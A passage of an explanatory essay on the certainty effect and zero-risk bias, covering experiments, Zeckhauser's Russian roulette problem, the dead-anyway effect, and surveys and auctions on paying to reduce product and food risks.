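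Choices about time offer some indirect support. In *Temptation*, Reddinger (2024) asked online workers to divide a tedious counting job between two weeks, once in advance and again on the first workday. When workers knew that the second decision would take effect, they put off work, behaving as if effort a week later counted for 58% as much as the same effort that day. When each decision had a 10% chance of taking effect, they showed no significant tendency to put work off. Certainty mattered, but a probability weighting function that is steep near 1 could explain this just as well as a separate bonus for certainty.

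### Gambles priced below their worst outcome

The bonus also implies that, if b is large enough, a person will prefer a certain $50 to a gamble that pays either $50 or $100. Expected utility and prospect theory both rule this out, because they place the value of a gamble between the values of its worst and best outcomes.

Gneezy, List and Wu (2006), in *The Uncertainty Effect*, reported this behaviour in experiments with more than 1,000 people, using both real purchases and hypothetical questions. People would pay less for an equal chance of a $50 or a $100 gift certificate than for a $50 certificate. Simonsohn (2009), in *Direct Risk Aversion*, examined several possible explanations and argued that people dislike uncertainty itself, apart from any concern about the outcomes.

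In *Valuing a Risky Prospect Less than Its Worst Outcome*, Ortmann, Prokosheva and colleagues (2007) claimed to make the effect disappear and suspected that the original instructions had confused people. A buyer who does not realise that she is sure to receive at least the $50 certificate has good reason to offer less. People may also offer less because buying a coin toss for a gift certificate is an odd transaction.

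*Is an Uncertain Prospect Less Preferred Than Its Worst Possible Outcome?* (Ahler and Sood, 2023) replicated the effect in two larger and more representative surveys, but qualified the finding for questions that state clearly that the buyer will get at least the worse prize. The way researchers ask for a value also matters. In the seven studies in *The Uncertain Value of Uncertainty* (Moon and Nelson, 2015), people seemed to have an irrational dislike of risky prospects when they answered open-ended pricing questions, such as how much they would pay. The paper challenged the idea that a strong dislike of risk explained this pattern.

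The effect is therefore weak evidence for a general taste for certainty, but it is a reason for caution about safety surveys, because contingent valuation often relies on open-ended pricing questions. If such questions lower the price people put on anything uncertain, they could lower the stated value of a partial risk reduction and make eliminating the risk look more valuable by comparison.

### Caution between several utility functions

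In 2015, Simone Cerreia-Vioglio, David Dillenberger and Pietro Ortoleva proposed a theory called cautious expected utility, in which a person is unsure how to value outcomes and has several utility functions in mind. For each function, she works out the sure sum that would be as good as the gamble. She then acts on the lowest of those sums:

value of a gamble = the lowest sure equivalent under any of her utility functions

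Suppose a gamble is worth $80 to someone under one utility function and $95 under another. If she is cautious, she uses the lower value, so she chooses a certain $90, which is worth $90 under both functions. Caution lowers the value of gambles but not of sure things, so it favors certainty even without a bonus for certainty. Unlike such a bonus, caution never makes her value a gamble below its worst outcome.

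The theory allows the usual certainty effect but rules out its reverse. If a person prefers a gamble to a sure thing even after this cautious discount, she must still prefer the gamble when both are mixed with the same third option. Blavatskyy and colleagues found reverse effects in some experiments, which counts against the theory, although random errors could have produced them.

Caution might explain why people prefer certain gains, but it cannot explain why so many gamble to avoid a certain loss. When Kahneman and Tversky cut the probabilities of both losses to a quarter of their original values, at least half of their respondents stopped choosing the gamble on the larger loss. This violates expected utility theory, under which scaling both probabilities equally should not change the choice.

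### Certainty as something easy to value

A 90% chance of $25 is harder to value than a sure $20 because it requires calculation. Oprea (2024) argued in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity* that this difficulty, more than any attitude to risk, produces much of the pattern that prospect theory describes. If he is right, the same pattern should appear in tasks that are equally difficult but involve no risk.

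Oprea showed people sets of 100 boxes containing money. In one set, 90 boxes held $25 and 10 were empty. For the lottery version, he would open one box at random and pay what was inside. For the riskless version, which he called a mirror, he would pay the average of all the boxes. The mirror for this set was therefore worth exactly $22.50, and any other valuation was a mistake.

The main experiment had 184 participants, and they made much the same mistakes with the mirrors, which carried no risk, as they did with the lotteries. They overvalued sets with a few full boxes and undervalued sets with many, and did the opposite for losses. This fourfold pattern was about 97% as strong in the mirrors as in the lotteries. People who departed most from the average payoff in one version also tended to do so in the other, with a correlation of 0.62. Among students with stakes five times as high, the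 pattern was weaker in both versions. It was 82% as strong in the mirrors as in the lotteries for this group.

Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity: Comment*, attributed Oprea's results to confusion among participants. Three quarters of the participants had made at least one error on the comprehension questions. Among the rest, the median participant valued mirrors correctly and valued lotteries as prospect theory predicts. On the research blog Data Colada, Simonsohn added that 21% of Oprea's participants had put a higher value on a worse set of boxes, compared with about 3% in earlier studies.

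Careless answers can look like probability weighting. A 10% chance of $25 is worth $2.50 on average, and a 90% chance is worth $22.50. If a fifth of participants pick a number at random between $0 and $25 and everyone else answers correctly, the average valuations will be $4.50 and $20.50. People will appear to overweight the small probability and underweight the large one, even though nobody does.

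Oprea's *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu* (2025) pointed out that the comprehension questions were meant to teach participants the task, and that error rates fell as they worked through them. Even among participants who made no errors, the average valuation of the mirrors departed from the correct one in the direction of prospect theory. Both sides are describing the same data, in which most of these participants valued the mirrors correctly and those who didn't mostly erred in the same direction.

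Bernheim and colleagues tested the certainty effect more directly in experiments with more than 4,000 people. They compared choices between gambles to choices in similar tasks without risk. When they made the absence of risk more obvious, or excluded tasks that people had misunderstood, the common-ratio effect became much weaker in the riskless tasks but remained strong in the gambles. Difficulty alone therefore seems unable to explain the effect, at least when people understand what they are choosing.

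Part of the dispute is about how to interpret prospect theory. Wakker (2025), in *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality*, accepts that riskless tasks can produce the pattern but denies that this refutes probability weighting. Kahneman and Tversky based their theory on general features of perception and never claimed that the resulting choices were rational. Wakker thinks difficulty helps explain why people weight probabilities as they do. Oprea, in *Reply to Data Colada [124]*, also says he did not mean to reject prospect theory as a description of behaviour. The disagreement matters for policy because a government has less reason to spend money on eliminating a risk if the certainty premium comes from confusion than if people would still endorse it after they understood the numbers.

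Theorists have begun to include the difficulty of evaluating gambles in formal models. *Decomposing the Cost of Complexity Under Risk* (2026) values a gamble at its expected utility minus a penalty that depends on how its probabilities are divided up. *A distance-based theory of lottery complexity* (2026) measures how far a gamble is from a sure outcome, taking into account how different the possible outcomes seem. In the first model, an even chance of $50 or $51 would be as hard to evaluate as an even chance of $50 or $100, but in the second it would be easier.

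Applied to safety, the difficulty account suggests that people pay extra to eliminate a risk because zero is the only level of risk they can value without effort. Explaining the other levels better should then raise what people will pay for partial reductions and shrink the premium for zero. Oprea's experiment cannot confirm this, because his fourfold tasks used chances between 10% and 90%, and participants never valued the removal of a small remaining risk.

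## The Russian roulette problem

Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 paper also includes a question they credited to the economist Richard Zeckhauser. Someone forces a woman to play one round of Russian roulette with a six-chamber revolver, but first offers to remove one bullet for a price. Would she pay as much to go from four bullets to three as from one to none?

Removing one bullet lowers the player's chance of dying by one in six, whether the gun holds one bullet or four. Kahneman and Tversky wrote that most people feel they would pay much more to remove the only bullet than to remove one of four, which would be a certainty premium. They reported this answer without measuring it, giving percentages for their money gambles but none for this question. They added that economic reasoning favors paying more to remove one bullet of four.

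### The expected-utility answer

Suppose the woman has wealth W, no heirs and no use for money after death. Let her utility equal her wealth if she lives and zero if she dies. The gun kills her with probability p, and for a payment x she can lower that probability by d. The most she should pay is the x that leaves her expected utility unchanged:

(1 − p + d)(W − x) = (1 − p)W

x / W = d / (1 − p + d)

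If the gun holds one bullet, p and d are both 1/6, so she should pay one sixth of her wealth to remove it. If it holds four, p is 4/6 and d is still 1/6, so she should pay one third of her wealth to remove one bullet.

| Bullets removed | Chance of survival before | Chance of survival after | Share of wealth she should pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| The only one | 5/6 | 1 | 1/6 |
| One of two | 4/6 | 5/6 | 1/5 |
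| One of three | 3/6 | 4/6 | 1/4 |
| One of four | 2/6 | 3/6 | 1/3 |
| One of five | 1/6 | 2/6 | 1/2 |
| One of six | 0 | 1/6 | All of it |
| Both of two | 4/6 | 1 | 1/3 |

With six bullets, the player is certain to die, so her money is worthless to her and she should give all of it for any chance of living. With fewer bullets, she is more likely to survive and miss the money she spends.

The last row is more surprising. Removing both of two bullets prevents twice as much risk as removing one of four, and it makes her completely safe, yet the two purchases are worth exactly the same. Each multiplies her chance of survival by one and a half. This equality doesn't require utility to rise in a straight line with wealth. For any utility function u that is zero at death, the largest payment satisfies

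u(W − x) / u(W) = (1 − p) / (1 − p + d)

and the right-hand side is 2/3 in both cases.

Her savings may limit how much she can offer, though. If being alive and penniless is more than five sixths as good to her as being alive with her savings, she should pay everything she has to remove the only bullet, and also to remove one of four. Because she would pay the same amount in both cases, we couldn't tell from her answers how she values certainty.

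### Landsburg's four questions

In 2011 the economist Steven Landsburg tested readers of his blog, The Big Questions, by asking them to compare paying to remove both of two bullets from a revolver with paying to remove one of four. In the post, *Another Rationality Test*, he says that almost everybody would pay more to remove both of two, and admits that he gave this answer himself, but he offers no survey figures. He argues that the payments should be equal through four questions, each of which asks how much a person with no heirs would pay to remove the bullet or bullets on offer.

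- Question A: a six-chamber gun holds two bullets, and both are for sale.
- Question B: a three-chamber gun holds one bullet, and it is for sale.
- Question C: there is a 50% chance of immediate execution and a 50% chance of having to play with the gun in question B, whose bullet is for sale.
- Question D: a six-chamber gun holds four bullets, and one is for sale.

A and B should have the same answer because each lets the player eliminate a one-in-three chance of death. C and D should also have the same answer. Three of the bullets in D cannot be removed at any price, and they kill the player half the time, as the execution does in C. The other half of the time, she faces three chambers, one of which holds the bullet she could have paid to remove.

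The remaining step is from B to C. If the execution goes ahead, what she paid makes no difference, and if it doesn't, she is in the same position as in question B. Several readers rejected this step. One thought improving the odds was worth more in a game she is certain to play than in one she may never reach. Another argued that the purchase does half as much good in C, so she should pay half as much for it. Landsburg replied that the money is also worth half as much to her in C, because there is a 50% chance she will be executed and won't miss it.

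As Landsburg told another reader, the disputed step relies on the independence axiom, the same principle as Allais's problems. Let P be paying and surviving for certain, and let Q be keeping the money and having a two-thirds chance of survival. In question B, the answer is the payment that makes P and Q equally good. Question C combines each option with the same 50% chance of execution, which lowers the chances of survival from 100% and 67% to 50% and 33%. This is a common-ratio problem with survival as the prize, so someone who would pay $15,000 to remove the bullet in B but not in C shows the certainty effect.

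One reader tried to extend the argument by replacing the execution with release. A 50% chance of going free and a 50% chance of facing the three-chamber gun is the same as facing a six-chamber gun with one bullet. If the execution doesn't affect the price, perhaps the release shouldn't either, in which case removing one bullet would be worth as much as removing two. Landsburg answered that a woman who goes free still cares how much money she has. The argument works only when the other half of the gamble leaves her with no use for money, as execution does.

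For the same reason, the equality disappears when no life is at risk. Another reader imagined pointing the gun at a $100 note that he could keep if the gun didn't fire. Removing both of two bullets would add $33 to the note's expected value, while removing one of four would add about half as much, and he would miss the money he paid whether or not the gun fired.

### The dead-anyway effect and public money

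Pratt and Zeckhauser (1996), in *Willingness to Pay and the Distribution of Risk and Wealth*, showed that the dead-anyway effect arises in general whenever a dollar is worth less to a person after death than before, which they consider the usual case. Someone with a fatal disease may sensibly spend almost everything on a small chance of a cure.

Pratt and Zeckhauser call an opposing force the high-payment effect. It appears when a few people bear a large risk and have to pay to remove it. Each dollar they spend leaves them poorer and makes the next one harder to give up. A community near a toxic waste dump might pay $1 million to eliminate a tenth of an expected death, but a typical resident who bore that whole risk alone would hardly pay that much. In a worked example with 100 people and one expected death, Pratt and Zeckhauser found that if a measure removed a quarter of the risk, total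 willingness to pay was higher when everyone shared the risk. If it removed only a tenth, the dead-anyway effect was stronger, and total willingness to pay was higher when a few people bore the risk.

A government that followed these private valuations would spend heavily on people close to death, using money from taxpayers who will mostly survive and could have used it themselves. Pratt and Zeckhauser therefore ask what people would agree to before they knew their own risk or wealth. If everyone were equally rich, they would want the last dollar spent on each risk to prevent the same number of deaths, since any other division would save fewer lives for the same money. A government can reach that result by multiplying each person's willingness to pay by the expected value of a dollar to her.

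Suppose the woman in the roulette example has $60,000. For a very small cut in her risk, she should pay at a rate of $72,000 per death avoided when the gun has one bullet and $180,000 when it has four. Her chances of living to use the money are 5/6 and 2/6, respectively. Multiplying each rate by the matching chance gives $60,000 in both cases, so a public fund should value removing one bullet equally whether it is the only one or one of four. Both the popular answer and the private expected-utility answer would be poor guides for the fund.

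The correction is more contentious when wealth differs. Pratt and Zeckhauser argue that people who did not yet know their own wealth would agree to spend more on protecting richer lives, because wealth makes life better. Someone who thinks the state owes everyone equal protection would reject that argument but could still accept the correction for the dead-anyway effect.

### Heirs, life insurance and annuities

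Landsburg's test requires people to ignore their heirs, which many find hard. If a dollar is worth as much to a woman after her death as before, because she cares about her children, the dead-anyway effect disappears. Removing one bullet is then worth the same however many others are in the gun, and removing two is worth about twice as much if the sums are small compared with her wealth. It is therefore not a mistake for someone thinking of her family to pay more to remove both of two bullets than to remove one of four. The usual answer to Zeckhauser's original question, however, requires a dollar to be worth more to her after her death than before.

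Breyer and Felder (2005), in *Mortality Risk and the Value of a Statistical Life*, describe how a person could value the same cut in risk less when the gun holds more bullets. A parent might have small savings, a large future income and no way to buy life insurance. If she lives, she will have plenty of money. If she dies, her children will lose her income and inherit only the savings, so each dollar saved matters more. If it matters twice as much, the expected value of a dollar is 7/6 of its value if she lives when the gun holds one bullet, and 10/6 when it holds four. She should therefore pay 30% less for the same very small cut in risk when there are four bullets than when there is one. Breyer and Felder call this the constrained-bequest effect.

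Their other objection concerns insurance. A person with no heirs could exchange her savings for an annuity, a contract that pays her only while she lives. A fairly priced annuity pays more to people who are less likely to survive, since those who die leave more money for the rest. She would then leave no savings behind if she died, so the dead-anyway effect disappears. If she is risk-averse, she will still pay more for safety when her risk is higher, but now because the larger annuity gives her more money to spare if she survives.

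| | No insurance available | Fairly priced insurance |
|---|---|---|
| No heirs | Pays more at higher risk | Pays more at higher risk, if risk-averse |
| Heirs, and wealth mostly in savings | Usually pays more at higher risk | Usually buys an annuity and pays more at higher risk |
| Heirs, and wealth mostly in future income | May pay less at higher risk | May buy life insurance and pay less at higher risk |

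Pratt and Zeckhauser had already limited their result to cases without complete insurance. They also state a theorem that if identical people could buy actuarially fair insurance in advance against turning out to be at high risk, their total willingness to pay would not depend on who ended up bearing the risk. Few people can buy such insurance, so this objection matters less in practice than the one about heirs.

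The evidence on actual behaviour is inconclusive. Breyer and Felder cite a 1987 survey by Smith and Desvousges in which most comparisons showed higher bids when the starting risk was lower. That fits both the constrained-bequest effect and the overweighting of small probabilities. In a 2001 study, Breyer and Grabka looked for signs that money matters less to people who are older or have recently been in hospital, and found no significant effect.

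Breyer and Felder suggested in an earlier version of their paper, *The Dead-Anyway Effect Revis(it)ed* (2002), that the reversed effect might help explain why so few people buy private annuities. State pensions stop at death, so they add to the wealth that heirs cannot inherit and make an annuity less attractive. But a person with a good state pension may simply feel no need for an annuity as well.

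### Can the usual answer be rational?

Some people accept that money is useless after death but still want to pay more to empty the gun. In 1988, the philosopher Richard Jeffrey sided with expected utility and attributed the usual answer to a failure of nerve.

One defence of the usual answer is that the standard calculation leaves out some of what people care about. It assigns the same value to being alive with a given amount of money, however dangerous the gun was. Suppose a person always pays more for a purchase that leaves fewer bullets in the gun, and prefers a small debt to a large one. A utility function can represent both preferences if the value of being alive depends on how many bullets she faced. Surviving a gun with three bullets must then be worth more to her than facing an empty one, perhaps because of the relief.

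This makes the usual answer consistent, but it also means she would pay more to go from one bullet to none than from five bullets to one, even though removing four bullets is four times as likely to save her life. Almost any choice can be made consistent by adding enough detail to the outcomes, so consistency alone is a weak defence.

Others argue that chances matter in themselves, so the value of a given change in the probability of death can depend on the starting probability. Raising the chance of survival from five in six to certainty may be a bigger improvement than raising it from two in six to three in six. This view openly contradicts expected utility theory instead of redescribing the outcomes to fit the theory.

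It also causes trouble when choices are made in stages. Suppose a woman would pay up to $20,000 to remove the bullet in Landsburg's question B but only $12,000 in question C, and removing it costs $15,000. A coin toss decides whether her captors execute her or make her play. Before the toss, she is in question C and plans not to pay. If she survives the toss, she is in question B and wants to pay, even though her plan already allowed for surviving. If she foresees this, she might pay $100 before the toss to make the later removal impossible, which would leave her $100 worse off than if she had simply declined to have the bullet removed.

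She could avoid that loss by sticking to a plan made in advance. But after surviving the toss, she would have to refuse to pay $15,000 to remove the bullet because of an execution that can no longer happen. A woman with identical preferences who had faced no coin toss would pay. Defenders of the usual answer must accept either that choices can depend on past risks in this way or that people will sometimes pay to limit their own later choices.

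Readers also asked whether the game would be played more than once, since only an empty gun is safe every time. Repetition does not change the expected-utility ranking. If the woman must play ten rounds and pays once at the start, she should pay 84% of her wealth to remove the only bullet and 98% to remove one of four. Removing both of two bullets is still worth the same as removing one of four.

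### Why the problem says little about small risks

The dead-anyway effect is large in Russian roulette because the risks are enormous. In Breyer and Felder's model without heirs or insurance, willingness to pay for a very small cut in risk is inversely proportional to the chance of survival, so it is two and a half times as high with four bullets in the gun as with one. Willingness to pay is only about 0.1% higher at a risk of 15 in 10,000 than at a risk of 5 in 10,000.

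Equal cuts at that level should therefore be worth almost the same, as they were in the earlier example of an injury risk. The constrained-bequest effect is just as small if a dollar is worth twice as much after death, so neither effect can explain why a shopper would pay several dollars more for the cut that reaches zero. Her reaction to a loaded gun is also a poor guide to whether she would pay that premium, because with the gun she is choosing between large chances of immediate death, and the price could be a third of everything she owns.

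## What people say they would pay to remove a risk

The shoppers Viscusi and colleagues surveyed in 1987 faced risks so small that the dead-anyway effect was negligible. Professional interviewers recruited 1,519 shoppers at a mall and a hardware store in Greensboro, North Carolina. All had used an outdoor insect spray or a toilet bowl cleaner in the past year, so they knew the kind of product they were asked about.

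Each shopper considered one product, an insecticide that cost $10 a bottle or a toilet cleaner that cost $2. The interviewer explained that misuse of the product caused two kinds of injury, each occurring 15 times for every 10,000 bottles. For the insecticide, the injuries were inhalation poisoning and skin poisoning. For the toilet cleaner, they were eye burns and lung damage from chloramine gas, which forms when someone mixes the cleaner with bleach. For shoppers with children under five, child poisoning replaced skin poisoning or eye burns.

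The interviewer then asked for the most the shopper would pay, on top of the current price, for each of five safer formulas:

- one that eliminated the first injury and left the other at 15
- one that eliminated the second injury and left the first at 15
- one that eliminated both
- one that cut both from 15 to 10
- one that cut both from 15 to 5.

In a sixth question, the interviewer asked what discount the shopper would want on a bottle that caused one more injury of each kind per 10,000.

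### The price of three equal steps

Subtracting the average answers from one another gives the value of three equal steps towards a product that causes neither injury.

| Cut in both injuries, per 10,000 bottles | Insecticide, no young children | Insecticide, young children | Toilet cleaner, no young children | Toilet cleaner, young children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 to 10 | $1.04 | $1.84 | $0.65 | $0.99 |
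| 10 to 5 | $0.34 | $0.54 | $0.19 | $0.24 |
| 5 to 0 | $2.41 | $5.71 | $0.83 | $0.99 |

In all four groups, shoppers valued the last step in reducing the risk at least four times as much as the middle one. Economic theory predicts instead that each step will be worth slightly less than the one before, since the shopper has less money left and is more likely to stay healthy enough to enjoy it. Viscusi and colleagues took this result as striking evidence of a certainty premium.

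They also counted the fall from the first step to the middle one as support for the theory. The theory does predict a fall, but a much smaller one. In the earlier example of a person with an income of $40,000, each step was worth about 0.1% less than the one before. The shoppers' values fell by 67% to 76%, and spending a dollar on insecticide does not make anyone poor enough to explain a drop that large.

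The size of the premium depends on which earlier step the last step is compared with. For insecticide buyers without young children, the premium is $2.07 against the middle step and $1.37 against the first. For toilet-cleaner buyers with young children, it is $0.75 against the middle step, but there is no premium against the first.

In each group, between 59% and 75% of people valued the last step above the middle one, and no more than 11% did the reverse, so a few very large offers do not explain the averages. This check is most useful for the 113 insecticide buyers with young children, whose offers for eliminating both injuries averaged $8.09 but varied widely, with a standard deviation of about $12.

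### One premium for each injury

Viscusi and colleagues gave three possible reasons for the premium. First, eliminating a risk spares the buyer the anxiety of living with it and the trouble of thinking about it. Second, she may overestimate small risks. If she hears "5 in 10,000" but believes the true figure is closer to 10, she will think a formula that eliminates the injury prevents about twice as many cases as it does. Third, she may believe the stated figure but give it too much weight when she chooses, as in prospect theory.

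The questions about separate injuries provide a test of the first reason. If a shopper wants to stop worrying about the bottle, removing the risk of one injury is not enough, because the other risk remains. She should therefore be willing to pay more to remove both risks together than the sum of what she would pay to remove each one alone.

| | Sum of the offers for removing each injury | Offer for removing both |
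|---|---|---|
| Insecticide, no young children | $3.90 | $3.78 |
| Insecticide, young children | $6.98 | $8.09 |
| Toilet cleaner, no young children | $1.82 | $1.67 |
| Toilet cleaner, young children | $2.44 | $2.22 |

None of the differences is statistically significant. People therefore seem willing to pay a premium for removing each injury the interviewer named, but nothing extra for a wholly safe product. Viscusi and colleagues concluded that anxiety and the effort of deciding were not the main causes of the premium. They thought a cause specific to each risk, such as overestimating low probabilities, was more likely.

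That conclusion is weaker than it looks. A parent can worry about child poisoning and inhalation separately, and feel relief when each risk is removed. The question about both injuries also came after the questions about each one, so a shopper could answer it by adding her two previous answers. Among insecticide buyers without young children, 46% gave exactly the sum, although this includes anyone who offered nothing for all three formulas.

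If the premium does apply to each named injury, its total depends partly on how the injuries are listed. A manufacturer that described inhalation poisoning as two conditions, one affecting the lungs and one the nerves, might be able to charge a premium for eliminating each.

### A poor fit with probability weighting

The next table compares the shoppers' answers with the two weighting functions from earlier, at the same settings. It shows the value of each step as a multiple of the first step's value.

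| | 15 to 10 | 10 to 5 | 5 to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tversky and Kahneman's function (g = 0.69) | 1 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| Prelec's function (a = 0.65) | 1 | 1.4 | 5.5 |
| Insecticide, no young children | 1 | 0.3 | 2.3 |
| Insecticide, young children | 1 | 0.3 | 3.1 |
| Toilet cleaner, no young children | 1 | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| Toilet cleaner, young children | 1 | 0.2 | 1.0 |

Under Tversky and Kahneman's function, the last step should be worth about 1.7 times as much as the middle one. Insecticide buyers without young children valued the last step about seven times as highly as the middle one, and those with young children more than ten times. Prelec's function gives a ratio of four, close to the answers about toilet cleaner. But both functions imply that the middle step is worth more than the first, and every group valued it far less. Bending the curve further to match the jump at zero makes this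 mismatch worse.

A scope failure like the one described earlier would explain both the fall and the jump. If shoppers pay roughly the same for any formula that is safer but not risk-free, preventing 10 injuries instead of 5 should add little to their offers, and it added only 24% to 32%.

On this account, part of the apparent premium comes from undervaluing the cut from 15 to 5. One way to remove that part is to assume that each cut of 5 is worth as much as the first, so eliminating both injuries is worth three times the offer for cutting them to 10. For insecticide, this gives $3.12 for buyers without young children and $5.52 for buyers with them. They offered $3.78 and $8.09, so a premium remains. For toilet cleaner, it gives $1.95 and $2.97, but buyers offered only $1.67 and $2.22, so the premium disappears.

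### How the questions may have shaped the answers

Nobody in the survey had to pay the amount they stated. *External Validity of Contingent Valuation* reports a field test in which the same people answered a hypothetical offer and then faced a real one. Everyone who had said no still refused, but some who had said yes did not buy. If shoppers overstate every amount by the same proportion, the premium is too large in dollars but the pattern across the three steps stays the same. If they overstate more for a product that sounds perfectly safe, the overstatement produces part of the pattern.

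The order of the questions may also have affected the answers. The 1987 survey asked about elimination first, and Viscusi and colleagues do not mention varying the order. A shopper who had already named a price for a formula that eliminated both injuries might have worked out the partial reductions as discounts from it, which could have made the premium larger or smaller. In a sister survey of 368 shoppers about bleach and drain opener, Magat and colleagues had half the sample answer one type of question first and half the other. They compared only the first set of answers, because earlier answers might influence later ones.

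The shoppers also never directly priced a cut from 5 injuries to zero. Every question started from 15, because the researchers feared that shoppers would stop believing the scenario if the current risk kept changing. In a cleaner design, researchers would tell one group that the current risk is 5 and another that it is 15, then ask both what they would pay for a cut of 5.

In answers to the sixth question, the direction of a change mattered much more than its size. Between 62% and 77% of each group refused, at any discount, to buy a bottle with one extra injury of each kind per 10,000. In a pilot with five extra injuries, almost everyone refused. Insecticide buyers without young children who named a figure wanted an average of $2.86 to accept one more injury of each kind. The group had offered only about $0.21 per injury of each kind to go from 15 to 10. *Reference Dependence Value of Risk*,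 which uses choices by 4,745 households, also finds that people demand more to accept a change for the worse than they will pay for an improvement, but attributes most of the gap to their reactions to changes in cost.

The shoppers without young children would pay nearly twice as much to eliminate two injuries as to eliminate one. They responded much more to the number of dangers on the card than to how often each occurred.

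Other surveys have the same difficulty with frequencies. Herrera-Araujo and colleagues suggest that researchers often present reductions in the risk of death that are too small to mean anything to respondents. *Contingent Valuation of Health Risk Reductions for Shellfish Products* describes a survey in which average offers rose with the size of the reduction, as theory requires, even though 42% of respondents gave the same value for two different reductions. It also cites Eom's 1992 report of interviews about pesticide residues. Respondents would pay extra for safer produce, but the amount did not depend on how much safer it was, perhaps because they were expressing a general concern about food.

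People can also respond too little to the severity of a harm. According to Food Safety News' *study consumers will pay for safer food* (2011), researchers asked 2,858 adults about paying more for chicken, ground beef or packaged deli meat that was less likely to make them ill. The amounts they offered did not rise in proportion to the quality-adjusted life years they stood to lose.

### Later surveys of water, heart disease and vaccines

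The later surveys below don't repeat the shoppers' three equal steps, so they give only indirect evidence about the premium. In *The Perception and Excessive Valuation of Small, Publicized Drinking Water Risks*, Viscusi, Huber and Bell (2020) asked people about a chemical in plastic bottles, a herbicide in tap water and traces of prescription drugs. Even people who were unsure whether they faced any risk offered very large sums to limit it, and the researchers warned that these offers might be unreliable measures of value. A shopper who will pay a lot to escape a danger that may not exist could easily appear to have a certainty premium, because she is paying to stop wondering whether she is at risk.

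In *Baseline risk and marginal willingness to pay for health risk reduction*, Gerking, Adamowicz and colleagues (2017) studied whether people value a given risk reduction more when their starting risk is low. They asked a nationally representative sample of American parents about their own or their child's risk of heart disease, then offered a hypothetical vaccine that would lower that risk by a stated percentage. When the starting risk was 40% below the average, parents would pay at least 70% more for each unit of risk removed.

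Probability weighting could produce this result, but so could people basing what they pay on the percentage by which a risk falls. Suppose a parent would pay $100 for any vaccine that cuts heart disease risk by a fifth. If the starting risk is 40% lower, the vaccine removes 40% less risk for the same $100, so she pays 67% more per unit of risk removed. Like Ben, she judges a reduction by the share of the risk it removes and values the last step no more than the others.

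Earlier findings on starting risk are also mixed. Gerking and colleagues cite four studies in which people valued the same reduction less when the starting risk was higher, three in which they valued it more, and two in which starting risk made no difference. If people reliably overweighted small probabilities, and nothing else varied with starting risk, the first result should be much more common.

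People may prefer a vaccine that is completely effective against some causes of a disease, even when it prevents no more cases overall. In *100% of anything looks good*, Li asked 470 people to compare two vaccines against viruses that cause cancer. One was 100% effective against viruses responsible for 70% of cases, and the other was 70% effective against viruses responsible for all cases. Both would prevent 70% of cases, but participants preferred the first. Like the shoppers' separate premium for each named injury, this preference reflects the appeal of eliminating one cause while others remain. Li's participants did not name a price, so the result does not show how much they valued complete effectiveness.

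### Evidence from real purchases

Auctions can replace hypothetical offers with real money, but it is hard to sell people a risk of exactly zero. Raw oysters that producers have treated after harvest come close. In *Consumer Valuation of Food Safety*, Bruner, Huth and colleagues (2014) auctioned such oysters, which they described as having no health risks. If people bid more for these than for ordinary oysters, the difference could include an extra amount for eliminating the risk entirely. To measure that amount, researchers would also need bids for oysters that were only partly safer.

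Brown, Cranfield and Henson (2003), in *Misassessed Risk in Consumer Valuation of Food Safety*, sold a partial reduction in risk. They gave each of 166 people at a Canadian university $20 and a plain chicken sandwich, then let them bid for a sandwich less likely to give them food poisoning. People had to eat their sandwiches after the auction. The highest bidder won and paid the second-highest bid, so it made sense for people to bid what the safer sandwich was worth to them.

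In half the sessions, the better sandwich lowered the chance of illness from 1 in 75,000 to 1 in 100,000. In the rest, it lowered the chance from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 125,000. The researchers estimated that an ordinary meal carries a risk of 1 in 125,000, and they used that as the safest option so that nobody would take on an unusual danger. Because no sandwich was risk-free, the experiment could test whether people pay for small improvements in safety, but not whether they would pay extra to remove the risk entirely.

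People seem to remain insensitive to the size of a risk even when they bid real money. Hayes, Shogren and colleagues (1995), in *Valuing Food Safety in Experimental Auction Markets*, found that bids stayed within a fairly narrow range across very different risks of food poisoning, even after people had bid repeatedly and learned the true probabilities. Bids to avoid one germ seemed to reflect a wish for safe food in general. Bidders also tended to underestimate low chances of illness, the opposite of what the overestimation account of the premium requires. Brown and colleagues add that people underestimated the risk from Salmonella but overestimated the risk from other germs.

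Ordinary shopping offers larger samples and more natural choices, but the risks are much less clear. In *Estimating Consumer Willingness To Pay To Reduce Food-Borne Risk*, Hammitt (1986) compared purchases of organic and conventional produce and reasonably estimated the extra value buyers placed on organic food. He could not convert these estimates into a reliable price for safety because the size of the risk that organic food avoids was extremely uncertain. Some buyers may also have believed that organic food eliminated a danger and others that it only reduced it, but they would all have paid the same price.

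## Removing one risk or reducing several

The shoppers in Greensboro could ask for a completely safe insecticide without giving up protection from other risks. Baron and colleagues included a harder choice in a questionnaire about toxic waste that they mailed to about 2,400 people, including judges, legislators and company executives.

### The landfill question

Respondents in one study read about two cities whose landfills leak into the groundwater. The leaks would cause 8 cases of cancer a year in the larger city, which has 2 million people, and 4 a year in the smaller one, which has 1 million. Money for cleanup was limited, and respondents ranked three plans. Every plan prevented 6 cases for half of the respondents, but for the other half, the plan with complete cleanup of the smaller city's landfill prevented only 5 in total.

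| Plan | Cases left in larger city | Cases left in smaller city | Cases prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the cases in both cities | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Concentrate on the larger city | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Complete cleanup in the smaller city, equal version | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Complete cleanup in the smaller city, worse version | 7 | 0 | 5 |

When all the plans prevented 6 cases, 18% of respondents ranked complete cleanup first, compared with the third expected if they had ranked the plans at random. Someone who cared about the number of cases and had even a slight preference for reducing a risk to zero should have ranked complete cleanup first, because it prevented as many cases as the other plans. The other 82% therefore had no such preference or cared more about something else.

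When complete cleanup prevented 5 cancer cases and the other two plans each prevented 6, 11% of respondents still ranked complete cleanup first and another 31% ranked it second. Baron and colleagues reported that 42% showed zero-risk bias, counting both groups because anyone who wants the fewest cancers should rank complete cleanup last. Most of that 42%, however, ranked a different plan first. If respondents had been asked to pick only one plan, about nine in ten would have picked one that prevented 6 cases.

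Careless answers would also raise the 42% more than the 11%. A person who ranks three plans at random has a two-in-three chance of not ranking complete cleanup last, but only a one-in-three chance of ranking it first. If 15% of respondents answered this way, they would account for 10 percentage points of the 42% and 5 of the 11%.

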